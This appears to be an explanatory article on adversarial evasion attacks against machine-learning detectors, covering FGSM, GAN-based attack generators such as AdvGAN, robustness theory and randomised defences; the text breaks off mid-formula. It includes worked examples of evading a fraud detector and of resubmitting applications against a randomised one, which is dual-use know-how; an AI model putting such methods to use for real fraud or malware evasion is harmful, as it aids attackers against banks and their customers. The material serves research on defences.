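# Generative models as a source of attacks on machine-learning defences

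## Detectors, evasion attacks and generative models

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. Engineers train it on examples whose class they already know, then run it on new ones. Banks, antivirus companies and network operators use classifiers as detectors to separate fraud or malware from legitimate inputs, and they block or investigate whatever the detector flags. Attackers therefore have a reason to alter their inputs until the detector classifies them as legitimate. Since about 2017, researchers have been building generative models (programs that learn from data to produce new data resembling it) that make such alterations automatically and in large numbers.

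### Two detectors

A malware detector usually works from a list of numbers computed from the file. Joyce, Zak and colleagues (2025), in *EMBER2024*, converted each Windows program in a collection of 3.2 million files into 2,568 numbers describing features such as the file's size, how often each byte value occurs, which of 76 telltale text patterns appear and whether the digital signature looks odd. They trained a classifier made of many small decision trees on files from one year and tested it on files from the following twelve weeks. Such a classifier gives each file a score, and the defender chooses the threshold above which a file counts as malicious. With the threshold set to flag 1% of harmless files, the classifier caught 94.48% of malicious ones.

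The classifier did much worse on 6,315 malicious files that had at first evaded all of the roughly 70 antivirus products on VirusTotal, a file-scanning service. Its area under the precision-recall curve, a summary measure of detection where 1 is perfect, fell from 0.997 to 0.572. Part of that fall occurred because the measure drops as malware gets rarer, and malware made up half of the ordinary test set but only about 2% of the set containing these files. But when Joyce and colleagues tested the classifier on files from malware families absent from the training data, malware was rarer still and the score was 0.899. So files that had escaped other products were hard for this classifier too, although nobody had designed them to evade it.

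Fraud detection is the same kind of problem with fewer inputs. *Turning the Tables* (Jesus, Pombal and colleagues, 2022) describes online applications for a bank account, each with thirty features, such as the applicant's age and employment status, whether the phone number is valid, and how many applications have come from the same postcode. The released records are synthetic, generated with CTGAN, a generative model for table rows, to protect the real applicants' privacy. About 1% of the real applications to a large European bank behind *Understanding Unfairness in Fraud Detection through Model and Data Bias Interactions* (2022) were fraudulent, so a program that called every application honest would be right almost 99% of the time. Because accuracy is therefore a poor guide, Jesus and colleagues fix the false-alarm rate at 5% and measure how much fraud the detector catches.

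If 1% of 100,000 applications are fraudulent, even a 5% false positive rate means flagging 4,950 honest people to catch at most 1,000 fraudsters. The defender therefore cannot keep lowering the threshold until no fraud gets through, and an attacker can still succeed by scoring just below it. Jesus and colleagues note that features that expose fraud for a while can lose their value once fraudsters learn to get around them.

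A detector works on numbers, while the attacker has to produce a real object, such as a program that runs or an application that a bank will process. Researchers call the numbers the feature space and the real objects the problem space. A change that is easy to make in feature space may have no counterpart in problem space.

### Evasion and what the attacker knows

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's current taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, NIST (2025), sorts attacks on predictive models mainly by the stage at which they happen and what the attacker wants. In an evasion attack, the attacker alters the inputs to a trained model in use, but not the model itself. In a poisoning attack, the attacker tampers with the training data or the model during training. In a privacy attack, the attacker seeks information, such as whether a particular person's record was in the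 training data. Model theft, which NIST calls model extraction and counts as a privacy attack, uses a model's answers to work out its design or build an equivalent. Theft is often a first step towards evasion, since an attacker with a good copy can test inputs on it.

An evasion attack produces an adversarial example, which is an input made or altered so that a model misjudges it while its true class stays the same. For example, a doctored photograph of a panda still shows a panda, and disguised ransomware still encrypts the victim's files. The model under attack is called the target model. The idea predates deep learning, and NIST traces it to work on spam filters in 2004 and earlier. The method behind most later attacks follows the model's gradients, and NIST dates it to two independent discoveries in 2013.

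How hard evasion is depends a good deal on the attacker's access to the target model. A white-box attacker knows the model's internals, including its structure and parameters. Few real attackers do, but defenders study this case to see how the system performs against the strongest opponent. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and read the answers. Those answers may include a confidence score, which shows whether a small change helped, or only the final label, which makes the search slower. According to NIST, recent methods can succeed with fewer than 1,000 queries. The attacker can instead train a substitute model on the target's answers and attack the substitute with white-box methods. The resulting attacks often work on the target too. An intermediate case matters in security and finance, where the attacker does not have the model but knows which features it uses or holds similar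 data.

Experiments also limit how far the attacker may change an input. The most common limit for images is the max norm, which lets the attacker change every feature, but none by more than a small amount ε (epsilon). Other limits cap the total size of the change or the number of features changed. Without a limit, replacing the panda with a photograph of a gibbon would count as a successful attack, even though the model would be correct to label the new image a gibbon. The attack success rate, the share of attacked inputs that the target model gets wrong, therefore means little unless the limit is also reported.

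Altered programs, network traffic and bank records must obey domain constraints as well as stay within a small ε. For example, the average packet size in a connection cannot exceed the maximum. NIST cites two studies of network detectors in which methods developed for continuous data, such as images, produced records that could not exist.

### The fast gradient sign method

The simplest white-box attack is also the easiest way to see why evasion works at all. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM:

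x' = x + ε·sign(∇L)

Here x is the original input and x' the altered one. L is the loss, which training minimises and which grows as the model's answer moves away from the correct label. The gradient ∇L gives the rate at which the loss changes as each feature of the input increases. The sign function keeps only the direction of each change, +1 or −1, so the attacker moves each feature by ε in the direction that increases the loss.

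Suppose a fraud detector uses two features, both scaled to run from 0 to 1: x₁, the rate of recent applications from the same postcode, and x₂, the time the applicant has spent at the current address. It computes the score

s = 3x₁ − 2x₂ − 0.5

and flags the application if s is above zero. A fraudulent application with x = (0.6, 0.5) scores 1.8 − 1.0 − 0.5 = 0.3, and the detector flags it. With the usual logistic loss for the correct label "fraud", L = log(1 + e⁻ˢ), the gradient at this point is about (−1.28, +0.85). Its signs are (−1, +1). For ε = 0.1 the attacker lowers the first feature and raises the second, which gives x' = (0.5, 0.6), and the new score is 1.5 − 1.2 − 0.5 = −0.2. The application passes, and the person behind it is still a fraudster.

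The score fell by 0.5, which is ε times the sum of the absolute weights, 0.1 × (3 + 2). For a linear detector, no other change within the same limit lowers the score more. Any ε above 0.06 would have been enough. Moving both features up by 0.1 would have raised the score to 0.4, so direction matters more than size. The example also shows the gap between the two spaces, because a fraudster can lie about an address but the bank computes the postcode rate from other people's applications.

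The attack gets easier with more features. If a detector had 1,000 features with an average absolute weight of 2.5, changing each by 0.0002 would produce the same fall of 0.5. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that this is also the main cause of adversarial examples in neural networks, because the networks, though not linear overall, behave almost linearly around any given input. They cited the success of such a crude method as evidence. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, FGSM with ε = 0.25 made one neural network misclassify 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

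FGSM was built for speed and does not look for the smallest change that would work, as *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) points out when comparing it with slower methods. Taking several smaller steps, with a fresh gradient each time, gives better results. FGSM also needs a nonzero gradient. The score of a detector made of decision trees, like the one for malware above, changes in jumps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. Against such a detector, the attacker has to use queries or a substitute model.

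### Generative adversarial networks

FGSM alters one input at a time. A generative model learns instead what a whole body of data looks like, and the kind that matters most here is the generative adversarial network, or GAN, which Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, introduced in 2014. It consists of two neural networks trained against each other. The generator G turns random noise z into an artificial record G(z). The discriminator D reads a record and outputs the probability that it came from the real data. Their comparison was with counterfeiters and police, each side improving because the other does. Formally the two networks play this game:

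min_G max_D V(D, G) = E_x[log D(x)] + E_z[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

E stands for an average, over real records x in the first term and over draws of noise z in the second. Each term has a maximum of zero, which the first reaches when the discriminator gives every real record a probability of 1, and the second when it gives every generated record a probability of 0. The discriminator is trained to increase the sum. The generator does not affect the first term, so it is trained to reduce the second by producing records that the discriminator classifies as real. The objective is called minimax because one side's gain is exactly the other's loss.

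A discriminator that scores real records 0.9 and fakes 0.1 achieves V = 2 log 0.9, or about −0.21. If the generator improves until its fakes score 0.5 while real records still score 0.9, V drops to about −0.80. Ideally, the fakes end up following the same distribution as the real data. The discriminator can then do no better than answer 0.5 every time, and V is −log 4, or about −1.39.

The discriminator learns how much more likely a record is under the real data than under the generator's output. The generator learns to map noise to plausible records without direct access to the real ones, using only the gradients passed back through the discriminator. Training alternates between one or more discriminator steps and one generator step. Goodfellow and colleagues proved that this process reproduces the data distribution exactly if the networks have unlimited capacity, but noted that the proof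 does not cover real networks. In practice, GANs are hard to train. *Generative Models for Security* (Bauer and Bindschaedler, 2021) describes two common failures: one network outpaces the other and learning stalls, or the generator settles on a few outputs that score well and misses the variety of the data. The original design also could not produce discrete values, which is a problem for tables with many categorical columns. CTGAN was designed to address this.

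Other generative models also appear in the attack literature. An autoencoder learns to compress each record into a short code and rebuild the record from it. Its rebuilding half can then turn new codes into new records. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from data a little at a time, and generates new data by repeating this process from pure noise. A language model learns to predict the next piece of a text from the pieces before it, and generates text by repeating that prediction.

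### Turning a generator into an attacker

A GAN on its own is not an attack. If a GAN trained on past fraudulent applications works perfectly, its output will look exactly like past fraud, and the bank's detector will catch it as often as it catches real fraud. The discriminator only separates real records from generated ones, and nothing in the GAN objective depends on whether a record looks honest or fraudulent.

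The change that makes an attacker is to add the target model to the training. The generator's output goes to the target as well as to the discriminator, and a second loss term measures how far the target's answer is from the one the attacker wants. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks*, wrote the whole objective for their system, AdvGAN, as

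L = L_adv + α·L_GAN + β·L_hinge

AdvGAN's generator takes an existing input x and outputs a change G(x) to add to it. The deception term L_adv is the target model's own loss on x + G(x), computed as if the attacker's preferred label were correct. For a fraud detector, that label would be "honest". L_GAN is the objective from the last section, and keeps the altered input looking like real data. L_hinge is zero while the change is below a chosen size, and increases as the change exceeds that size. The weights α and β set how much realism and a small change matter relative to deception.

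An earlier system by Baluja and Fischer (2017), in *Adversarial Transformation Networks*, had no discriminator and only penalised the distance between the altered image and the original. Its results show the trade-off between fooling the target and preserving the image. With a heavy penalty, one generator got the target to classify a digit as the chosen class in 69.1% of cases. A penalty a tenth as large raised this to 95.9%, but the digits were visibly more distorted. Adding a discriminator need not reduce the success rate. When Xiao and colleagues removed the GAN term from their objective, success on digits fell from 98.3% to 91.1% under the same limit on the change. However, that result is for small images, which only have to look real. An altered program also has to run, and fooling a discriminator does not ensure that it will.

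Training such a generator requires gradients from the target model, so the attack is white-box during training. Once trained, the generator needs no further access to the target. For the black-box case, Xiao and colleagues replaced the target with a substitute model. They alternated between training the generator against the current substitute and training the substitute on the target's outputs for the generator's latest examples.

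A generator can also produce entirely new inputs from noise, as in *Customizing an Adversarial Example Generator with Class-Conditional GANs* (2018). Records generated this way in order to be misclassified are synthetic evasion data. The attacker doesn't have to stay close to an existing record, but the true class of the new record is harder to establish. Altered malware keeps the class of the original as long as its function is intact, whereas a record generated from noise has no original, so someone has to establish that it represents a real fraud or a working attack before a "legitimate" verdict counts as an error.

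The practical attraction of a trained generator is speed. Optimising each input separately is thorough but slow. Xiao and colleagues reported that it took more than three hours for 1,000 images, against 0.06 seconds for FGSM and less than 0.01 seconds for AdvGAN, excluding AdvGAN's training time. If training took an hour, the attacker would recover that time after roughly 330 images compared with per-input optimisation, but only after at least 60 million compared with FGSM. Speed is therefore a reason to prefer a generator to per-input optimisation, but hardly a reason to prefer it to FGSM. Its main advantages over FGSM are that its outputs are more realistic and that it doesn't need the target model after training.

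The drawback of that independence is that the generator has learned the weaknesses of one particular model. Baluja and Fischer tested a generator that succeeded 82.5% of the time against the classifier it had trained on, but between 7.7% and 28.9% of the time against four other classifiers for the same digits. A defender who replaces the model may therefore force the attacker to train the generator again.

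### Fixed defences and attackers who adapt

A static defence is one that the defender fixes before the attack and does not change in response to it. Most detectors are static between retrainings, however they were built.

This includes detectors built by adversarial training, which means training a model on adversarial examples with their correct labels. Goodfellow and colleagues added FGSM examples to their digit classifier's training, generating new ones as the model changed, and its error rate on such examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. NIST still lists adversarial training among the three most promising defences against evasion, but notes that it usually reduces accuracy on ordinary inputs and requires a lot of computing. The examples also stop changing when training ends, and the 17.9% error rate applies only to FGSM, although an attacker can use other methods.

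An adaptive attack is one that the attacker designs or retrains against the particular defence in place. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines it as an attack built after the defence is completely specified, in which the attacker may use everything known about the defence and must respect only the limits agreed for the test. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, call such attacks the de facto standard for evaluating defences. Running last year's generator against this year's detector is therefore not an adaptive attack unless the attacker retrains the generator on the new detector. An attacker can also combine two or more kinds of method in a hybrid attack, such as a generator and a search that refines its output.

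## What the theory says about generated attacks and fixed defences

An adaptive attack needs a target model with weaknesses, a way to find them, and the chance to respond after the defender has chosen a model. Theorists have mostly studied these conditions one at a time. Their results are exact but rest on assumptions that real detectors only partly meet.

### Weaknesses that every classifier must have

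Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, asked how robust a classifier can be when a generative model produces the data. Their generator turns a latent vector, a list of d independent numbers drawn from the standard normal distribution, into an image. The classifier can be any function that gives each image a label, so it divides the space of latent vectors into regions, one for each label. The question is then how far a typical latent vector lies from a region with a different label.

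The answer comes from the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, a known theorem about the normal distribution. Let Φ(t) be the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. If a region has probability Φ(a), then the region together with all points within distance η of it has probability at least Φ(a + η). A region with a flat boundary meets this minimum exactly, so no other region of the same probability has less probability just outside its edge.

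Suppose a classifier labels half of the data "honest" and half "fraud". The honest region has probability 0.5, which is Φ(0), so the points in it or within distance 2 of it have probability at least Φ(2), or 0.977. Of the 0.5 labelled fraud, at least 0.477 therefore lies within distance 2 of a point labelled honest. The same holds the other way round, so at least 95% of all points lie within distance 2 of a point with the other label. With 100 latent numbers, a typical latent vector has length √100 = 10, so a change of a fifth of that length is enough to switch the label of most points. With 10,000 latent numbers, the typical length is 100 and the distance is still 2, or 2% of the length.

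Detectors usually flag far less than half of their inputs, which leaves a larger share of the flagged region close to inputs that pass. If a detector flags 1% and passes 99%, the passed region has probability Φ(2.33). Adding all points within distance 2 of that region raises the probability to at least Φ(4.33), which is above 0.99999. More than 99.9% of what the detector flags therefore lies within distance 2 of something it passes.

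Deriving these latent-space distances requires no assumption about the generator. To convert them into distances between images, Fawzi and colleagues assume that the generator is smooth. In the simplest case, a latent step of length η changes the image by at most L·η for some constant L, so a change of size 2L is enough to alter the classification of most images. This change is small relative to the image if L is small compared with √d. The smoothness assumption fits generators of tabular data less well, because a short latent step can switch a categorical column from one value to another. Fawzi and colleagues also point out that conditional generators can count as non-smooth, because they use a different function for each class.

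They also proved a result about transfer, which matters to an attacker with a substitute model. Suppose two classifiers disagree on at most 2% of the data and neither gives any one label to more than 48% of it. Then for at least 79% of inputs, some change corresponding to a latent distance of 2 alters both classifiers' answers. The theorem guarantees only that this shared change exists, and the change an attacker computes on the substitute may be a different one.

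Fawzi and colleagues trained a GAN on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, and estimated its smoothness. For a quarter of the images, their bound implies that a change of 10% of the image's size can alter the answer of any classifier. Against a network built by adversarial training, a change of about 0.2% was enough. This network was thus about fifty times more fragile than the bound requires, so most of its fragility has other causes and defenders have room to improve. The gap was much smaller in latent space. For photographs of house numbers, the bound there was within a factor of three of the change the attacks needed.

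### When the true class changes too

The theorem counts any change in the classifier's answer, whether or not the new answer is wrong, which is a serious objection to reading it as a theorem about adversarial examples. It holds for every function, including the one that gives each input its true class. If a perfect fraud detector flagged half of all inputs, 95% of inputs would still be within distance 2 of an input with the other label, and the detector would classify both correctly. Fawzi and colleagues conclude instead that if small changes really do not fool people, a smooth generator with very many latent dimensions cannot be a correct model of natural images.

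The inequality does limit robustness against genuine errors if one applies it to the inputs that a classifier gets wrong. Take a classifier with a 1% error rate and 100 latent dimensions. The error region has probability Φ(−2.33), so at least Φ(0.67), or 75%, of all points lie in it or within distance 3 of it. Cutting the error rate to 0.1% lowers that minimum only to 46%. An attacker who generates records from scratch could therefore start almost anywhere and be fairly close to a real mistake. But the mistake may be one the attacker can't use, such as an honest application that the detector flags.

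Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, define an on-manifold adversarial example as an altered input on the data manifold that the model misclassifies, although its original class is still the most probable one under the true data distribution. The data manifold is the thin set of inputs that real data can occupy within the much larger space of all possible inputs.

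Stutz and colleagues tested the idea on data with a known manifold, which they made by shifting, rotating, scaling and shearing images of the letters A to J from 1,000 fonts. They then ran ordinary attacks, which change pixels freely within a limit, and found that the closest real letter image to each result was almost always the original. The attacks had moved nearly straight off the manifold, into patterns that never occur in the data. For on-manifold attacks, they changed the transformation instead of the pixels and kept the letter and font fixed. On other data sets, they trained a separate generative model for each class and searched its latent space.

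As the number of training images rose from 250 to 40,000, the classifier's error rate on new images and the success rate of on-manifold attacks both fell, but the success rate of ordinary attacks hardly changed. Stutz and colleagues conclude that on-manifold adversarial examples are generalisation errors, the mistakes any model makes on new data.

Attacks from a generator that imitates real data closely therefore exploit weaknesses that more and better training data reduces, while small unrealistic changes exploit weaknesses that data alone does not fix. Generated attacks can still do harm when the error rate is low, because that rate describes inputs that arrive by chance and an attacker deliberately picks inputs that cause errors. The evidence is also less clear where the manifold is unknown. On images of clothing, the link between error rate and on-manifold attacks was weaker, which Stutz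 and colleagues attribute to generators that did not reproduce real errors closely enough. The generators also preserve an image's true class only as well as they have learned it.

### Can a network learn the ideal attack?

Even if every classifier has weaknesses, a generator might be unable to learn where they are. Haldar and Song (2023), in *On Neural Network Approximation of Ideal Adversarial Attack*, addressed this by treating the attack as a function. For an input x with correct label y, the ideal attack is the change that raises the target model's loss the most:

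λ*(x, y) = the λ of size at most ε that maximises L(f(x + λ), y)

For a linear detector, such as the two-feature one used above to explain FGSM, the best change is the same for every fraudulent application, so a generator would only have to learn one change for each label.

For other models, Haldar and Song trace a path that starts at x and follows the direction in which the loss rises fastest. If the path reaches the edge of the permitted range, it continues along the edge until the loss can rise no further. FGSM takes a single large step along this path, and projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard stronger attack, takes many small ones. Inputs whose paths lead to the same peak form a region. The ideal change varies smoothly with the input within a region, but it can jump at the border between two regions because paths from either side lead to different peaks. The ideal attack is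 therefore a function made of smooth pieces.

Neural networks can approximate such functions. Haldar and Song proved that, for any tolerance, a large enough network can match the ideal change to within that tolerance except on a small set of inputs near the borders. The size that their proof guarantees to be enough depends on how smooth the function is and on the dimension of the data. If the smoothness is 2, halving the error multiplies this size by about 2 for two-dimensional data and by about 1,000 for 20-dimensional data. Smaller networks may also be enough.

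Haldar and Song present AdvGAN, the attack generator described in the previous section, as a special case of their framework. They add the discriminator's term to the loss, and the hinge term serves as the size limit ε. AdvGAN does not fit the framework exactly, because the best discriminator depends on everything the generator currently produces. The loss therefore changes as the generator learns, while the approximation theorem concerns a fixed loss. The framework also covers only changes to a given input, so it does not apply to records generated from noise.

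It also requires the loss to be smooth almost everywhere, with a finite number of peaks and other flat points, no two closer together than ε. This excludes detectors made of decision trees, which have no gradient to follow. The approximation theorem shows that a good attack network exists, but training may not find it. A further theorem gives the rate at which training improves with more data, assuming that the training procedure gets close to the best available network.

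In small experiments on four artificial two-dimensional data sets, the learned attack pointed in nearly the directions the theory predicts. It caused fewer misclassifications than PGD on two of the data sets and about as many on another, though PGD had access to the target model for every new input and the learned attack did not. The theorem makes generated attacks plausible for high-dimensional data, but only experiments can show how well they work.

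### A game between detector and attacker

An attack generator is trained against one particular target model, and the defender can then respond. Game theory can be used to study whether this exchange ever settles down. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of choices, one for each side, where neither side can gain by changing only its own.

Suppose a bank has two fraud detectors, and a fraudster can write the same fraudulent application in two variants.

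| | Variant A | Variant B |
|---|---|---|
| Detector 1 | caught | evades |
| Detector 2 | evades | caught |

If the bank always runs the same detector, a fraudster who knows which one evades it every time, by sending variant B against detector 1 or variant A against detector 2. No pair of fixed choices is an equilibrium, because in each pair either the bank or the fraudster would do better by switching.

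Now suppose the bank picks detector 1 with probability p for each application. Variant A evades with probability 1 − p and variant B with probability p, and the fraudster chooses the better one. With p = 0.7, the fraudster sends variant B and evades 70% of the time. The bank does best with p = 0.5, where both variants evade half the time. The fraudster can guarantee the same 50% by choosing each variant with equal probability, without knowing the bank's choice. If the fraudster always sent variant A and the bank found out, the bank would run detector 1 and catch every attempt. When both sides choose with equal probability, neither can do better by changing only its own strategy, so this is a mixed Nash equilibrium.

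For longer lists of detectors and attacks, linear programming can find the best mixture efficiently. *Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning* (2022) builds a table from known attacks and defences. Its solution accounts only for what is in the table, which would not include a generator that an attacker later trains against the mixture.

Real detectors and attacks form a continuum of possibilities. Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, studied a game of this kind for two classes, with an attacker who can move every input by up to a fixed distance. Without a penalty for moving inputs, the game can have a pointless equilibrium in which the attacker pushes every input towards the decision boundary, even where this achieves nothing, and the defender has no better boundary to switch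 to. Pinot and colleagues therefore gave the attacker a small penalty, either for each input altered or for the distance moved. They proved that no equilibrium between a fixed classifier and a fixed attack then exists.

When the attacker is penalised for each input it alters, the best attack moves every input it can get across the boundary and leaves the rest unchanged. This clears a strip along one side of the boundary of the class that used to belong there. The inputs left in the strip belong to the other class, so the defender's best response is to relabel it. That moves the boundary, and the old attack is no longer the best one.

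Adversarial training goes through the same cycle, because a model trained against the current best attack has a different best attack. The result also limits attacks meant to work on every model. In this game, an attack chosen without seeing the classifier can guarantee strictly less than one tailored to it. A defender who commits to a fixed classifier gives the attacker the advantage of tailoring the attack.

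Pinot and colleagues then showed that for any fixed classifier, some random mixture does better. They take the classifier, work out the best attack on it, and add a second classifier that is the best response to that attack. With suitable probabilities, the mixture has strictly lower risk than the original, even when the attacker adapts to it. The theorem doesn't give the size of the reduction, which can be small. In their toy example of points near a boundary, the attacker could fool the original classifier on eight points, an adversarially trained one on seven, and the mixture on 6.5 on average. In a test on CIFAR-10, a mixture of two networks classified 55% of attacked images correctly, against 42% for adversarial training alone. Such figures need caution, because *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) reports that existing methods for building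 random mixtures are more vulnerable than first claimed.

In that analysis only the defender randomises. Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues (2021), in *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game*, let both sides randomise and proved that an equilibrium then exists, at least to any desired precision. The lowest error rate that a defender can guarantee against an attacker who knows the mixture equals the highest that an attacker can guarantee without seeing the classifier. In the bank's game both are 50%. An attacker therefore gains nothing from learning the probabilities of an optimal mixture, even though the defender never changes them.

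This doesn't make the guaranteed error rate low, and finding the optimal mixture is usually intractable. Meunier and colleagues approximated it on CIFAR-10 with up to four networks. The mixtures beat ordinary adversarial training by a little over one percentage point, and training with four networks took about twelve times as long.

### When randomising gains nothing

Randomising cannot help if the same variant evades every detector in the mixture. It also does not help when there is no attacker, because the best fixed classifier then has the same error rate as the best mixture. Meunier and colleagues proved that if the classes are far enough apart, some fixed classifier is optimal under attack.

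A stronger result applies to any detector that only decides between "flag" and "pass". Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification*, showed that for every randomised classifier with two classes, some fixed classifier does at least as well under attack. To see why, let q(x) be the probability that the randomised classifier flags input x, and consider the fixed rules that flag x whenever q(x) exceeds a threshold between 0 and 1. Averaged over all thresholds, these rules have exactly the randomised classifier's error rate under attack, so at least one of them must do no worse than it does.

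In the bank's game, the mixture flags each variant with probability 0.5. A threshold of 0.4 gives a rule that flags an application if either detector does, which catches both variants every time. The bank looked helpless only because the table left out this rule. Meunier and colleagues' introductory example also leaves out a better option. Their coin flip between two classifiers lowers the error rate under attack from 1 to 3/4, but a classifier that gives every input the same label would have an error rate of 1/2.

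The combined rule can raise more false alarms than the coin flip, however. If each detector wrongly flags 5% of honest applicants, and they flag different people, the combined rule wrongly flags 10%, while the coin flip still flags 5%. So a bank with only these two detectors and a strict limit on false alarms may still prefer to randomise.

This seems to contradict Pinot and colleagues, who found that a mixture can always improve on a fixed classifier. The results differ because their attacker incurs a penalty for altering an application. If that penalty equals the value of 0.6 successful evasions, the attacker gains from an attack that always works but loses from one that works half the time. A mixture can therefore deter attacks that would be worth making against a fixed classifier. Without the penalty, the attacker tries everything and this benefit disappears.

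With three or more classes, randomising can help even when the attacker faces no penalty for altering inputs. Suppose three equally common inputs come from different classes, such as three malware families, and the attacker can alter any two of them into the same input but never all three. A fixed classifier must give each shared input one label, so it can protect at most one of the three originals and errs at least 2/3 of the time. A classifier that picks between the two possible labels with equal probability errs only half the time. In *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification*, Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues (2025) identified three structural conditions that the data must meet for randomising to help in discrete cases like this one.

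*On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* proves that even a badly chosen mixture, which picks one classifier at random from a set, is never worse under attack than the worst classifier in the set. Averaging the classifiers' scores into one fixed answer has no such guarantee, and the paper constructs a case in which the average is worse than every classifier in the set.

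### What the attacker is assumed to know

Pinot and colleagues, like Meunier and colleagues, model an attacker who has unlimited computing power and knows how the data are distributed, what every classifier in the mixture does and how likely the defender is to use each one. Real attackers know less, so a guarantee against this attacker also covers a black-box attacker who makes a single attempt.

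The benefit of randomising depends on the attacker not knowing which classifier the defender will draw for the next input. The models also count only one attempt per input. A fraudster who can resubmit a rejected application, with a fresh draw each time, has a 1 − 0.5ᵏ chance of evading the coin-flipping bank within k attempts, which is 87.5% for three attempts and about 97% for five. If the bank tries to prevent this by drawing one detector for the whole day, the fraudster can identify it with a single test application and send the variant it misses until the next draw.

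## Experiments with image classifiers

Theory does not establish how well a trained generator attacks a real network. Researchers have often tested this on images, where anyone can see what an altered input shows. Several studies assume, without asking people, that the true class has stayed the same. This assumption is riskier when attackers generate entirely new images than when they make small changes to existing ones.

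### How AdvGAN learns to deceive a target

AdvGAN learns a change G(x) to add to an existing image x. Xiao and colleagues trained it on the weighted sum of three terms introduced earlier:

L_adv = E[ℓ(x + G(x), t)]

L_GAN = E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(x + G(x)))]

L_hinge = E[max(0, ‖G(x)‖₂ − c)]

E is an average over the training images, t is the wrong label the attacker wants, and ℓ measures how far the target model is from giving that label. In the experiments, ℓ was the highest score the target gave to any other class minus its score for t, with a minimum of zero. If the attacker wants a handwritten 3 classified as a 7, and the target's two highest scores are 8 for "3" and 5 for "7", the loss is 3. Once "7" has the highest score, the loss is zero and this term no longer pushes the generator to change the image.

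L_GAN is the usual GAN objective, with altered images in place of images generated from noise. L_hinge limits the length of the change, ‖G(x)‖₂, which is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. With c = 2, a change of length 2.5 adds a penalty of 0.5, and a change shorter than 2 adds none. Leaving small changes unpenalised helps the attacker. Without the discriminator, the generator succeeded on 91.1% of digits with the hinge term and 86.2% when Xiao and colleagues instead penalised every change in proportion to its length.

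No pixel could change by more than 0.3 in MNIST digits, whose pixels run from 0 to 1, or by more than 8 in CIFAR-10 photographs, whose pixels run from 0 to 255. A generator trained on the target's own gradients fooled a Wide ResNet, a large network for CIFAR-10, 99.3% of the time.

### Updating the substitute together with the generator

A black-box attacker has to train the generator on a substitute model f instead. If f has learned to match the target b only on ordinary images, the generator is likely to find changes that cause errors in f but not in b.

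Xiao and colleagues dealt with this by updating the generator and the substitute in turn. Each round has two steps:

1. Keep the substitute fixed, and train the generator and discriminator on the full objective with f in place of the target.
2. Keep the generator fixed, submit its latest images to the target, and train f to reduce H(f(x), b(x)) + H(f(x + G(x)), b(x + G(x))).

H is the cross-entropy, which is lowest when the substitute's output equals the target's. If the latest images fool only the substitute, the second step uses the target's answers to correct it. The generator then has to find other changes, and in time it finds ones that fool both models.

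| Target model | Success with a fixed substitute | Success with an updated substitute |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, network A | 30.7% | 93.4% |
| MNIST, network B | 66.6% | 90.1% |
| MNIST, network C | 87.3% | 94.0% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 10.3% | 78.5% |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | 13.3% | 81.8% |

On CIFAR-10, updating the substitute turned an attack that mostly failed into one that mostly worked. It mattered least for network C, probably because the substitute had the same architecture. But updating requires the attacker to keep querying the target throughout training, whereas a fixed substitute needs the target's answers only once, on ordinary images.

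These figures rest on the assumption that each altered image still shows what the original showed. Xiao and colleagues tested human perception on a different set of 100 larger photographs, each altered by at most 0.01 per pixel and misclassified by the target model. Fifty online workers saw pairs of original and altered photographs and chose the altered one as more realistic 49.4% of the time, about what guessing would give. The workers judged realism, not what the images showed, but a change that small is very unlikely to alter the class. The assumption is weaker for the digits, where a pixel could change by nearly a third of its range.

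### Adversarially trained targets and the MNIST challenge

Xiao and colleagues also tested AdvGAN on models that had been adversarially trained on FGSM examples, on examples taken from several models, or on examples from a stronger attack with many steps. AdvGAN's success rate fell to between 5.6% and 29.5%. FGSM and a slower optimisation method had lower success rates in almost every comparison, although FGSM reached 9.0% against one of the digit networks, where AdvGAN reached 6.6%.

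The attacker in these tests did not know about the defence. Xiao and colleagues trained the generator on the undefended model and then submitted the generated images to the defended one. The low success rates therefore show how poorly the attack transfers between the models. An attacker who retrained the generator on the defended model could succeed more often.

The MNIST challenge is a public contest in which researchers attack an adversarially trained digit classifier, changing each pixel by at most 0.3. AdvGAN took first place among the black-box attacks by reducing the classifier's accuracy to 92.76%. The classifier therefore misclassified only about 7% of the images, and the attack caused even fewer errors than that, since the classifier also misclassifies 1.6% of unaltered digits. When the generator was trained on the defended classifier with access to its internals, AdvGAN reduced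 the accuracy to 88.93%, compared with 91.69% for the optimisation method.

### Images with no original

The contest's limit only makes sense if the attacker starts from an existing image. In *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018) removed that requirement. They define an unrestricted adversarial example as any realistic image that people put in one class and the classifier puts in another. An attacker could put stickers on an existing stop sign, for instance, or make a new one in a different font or size that drivers would still recognise.

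Song and colleagues first trained a conditional GAN on ordinary images. Its generator g(z, y) turns noise z and a class y into an image of that class. The target model plays no part in this training. The attacker then keeps the generator fixed and searches for noise that minimises

L₀ + λ₁·L₁ + λ₂·L₂

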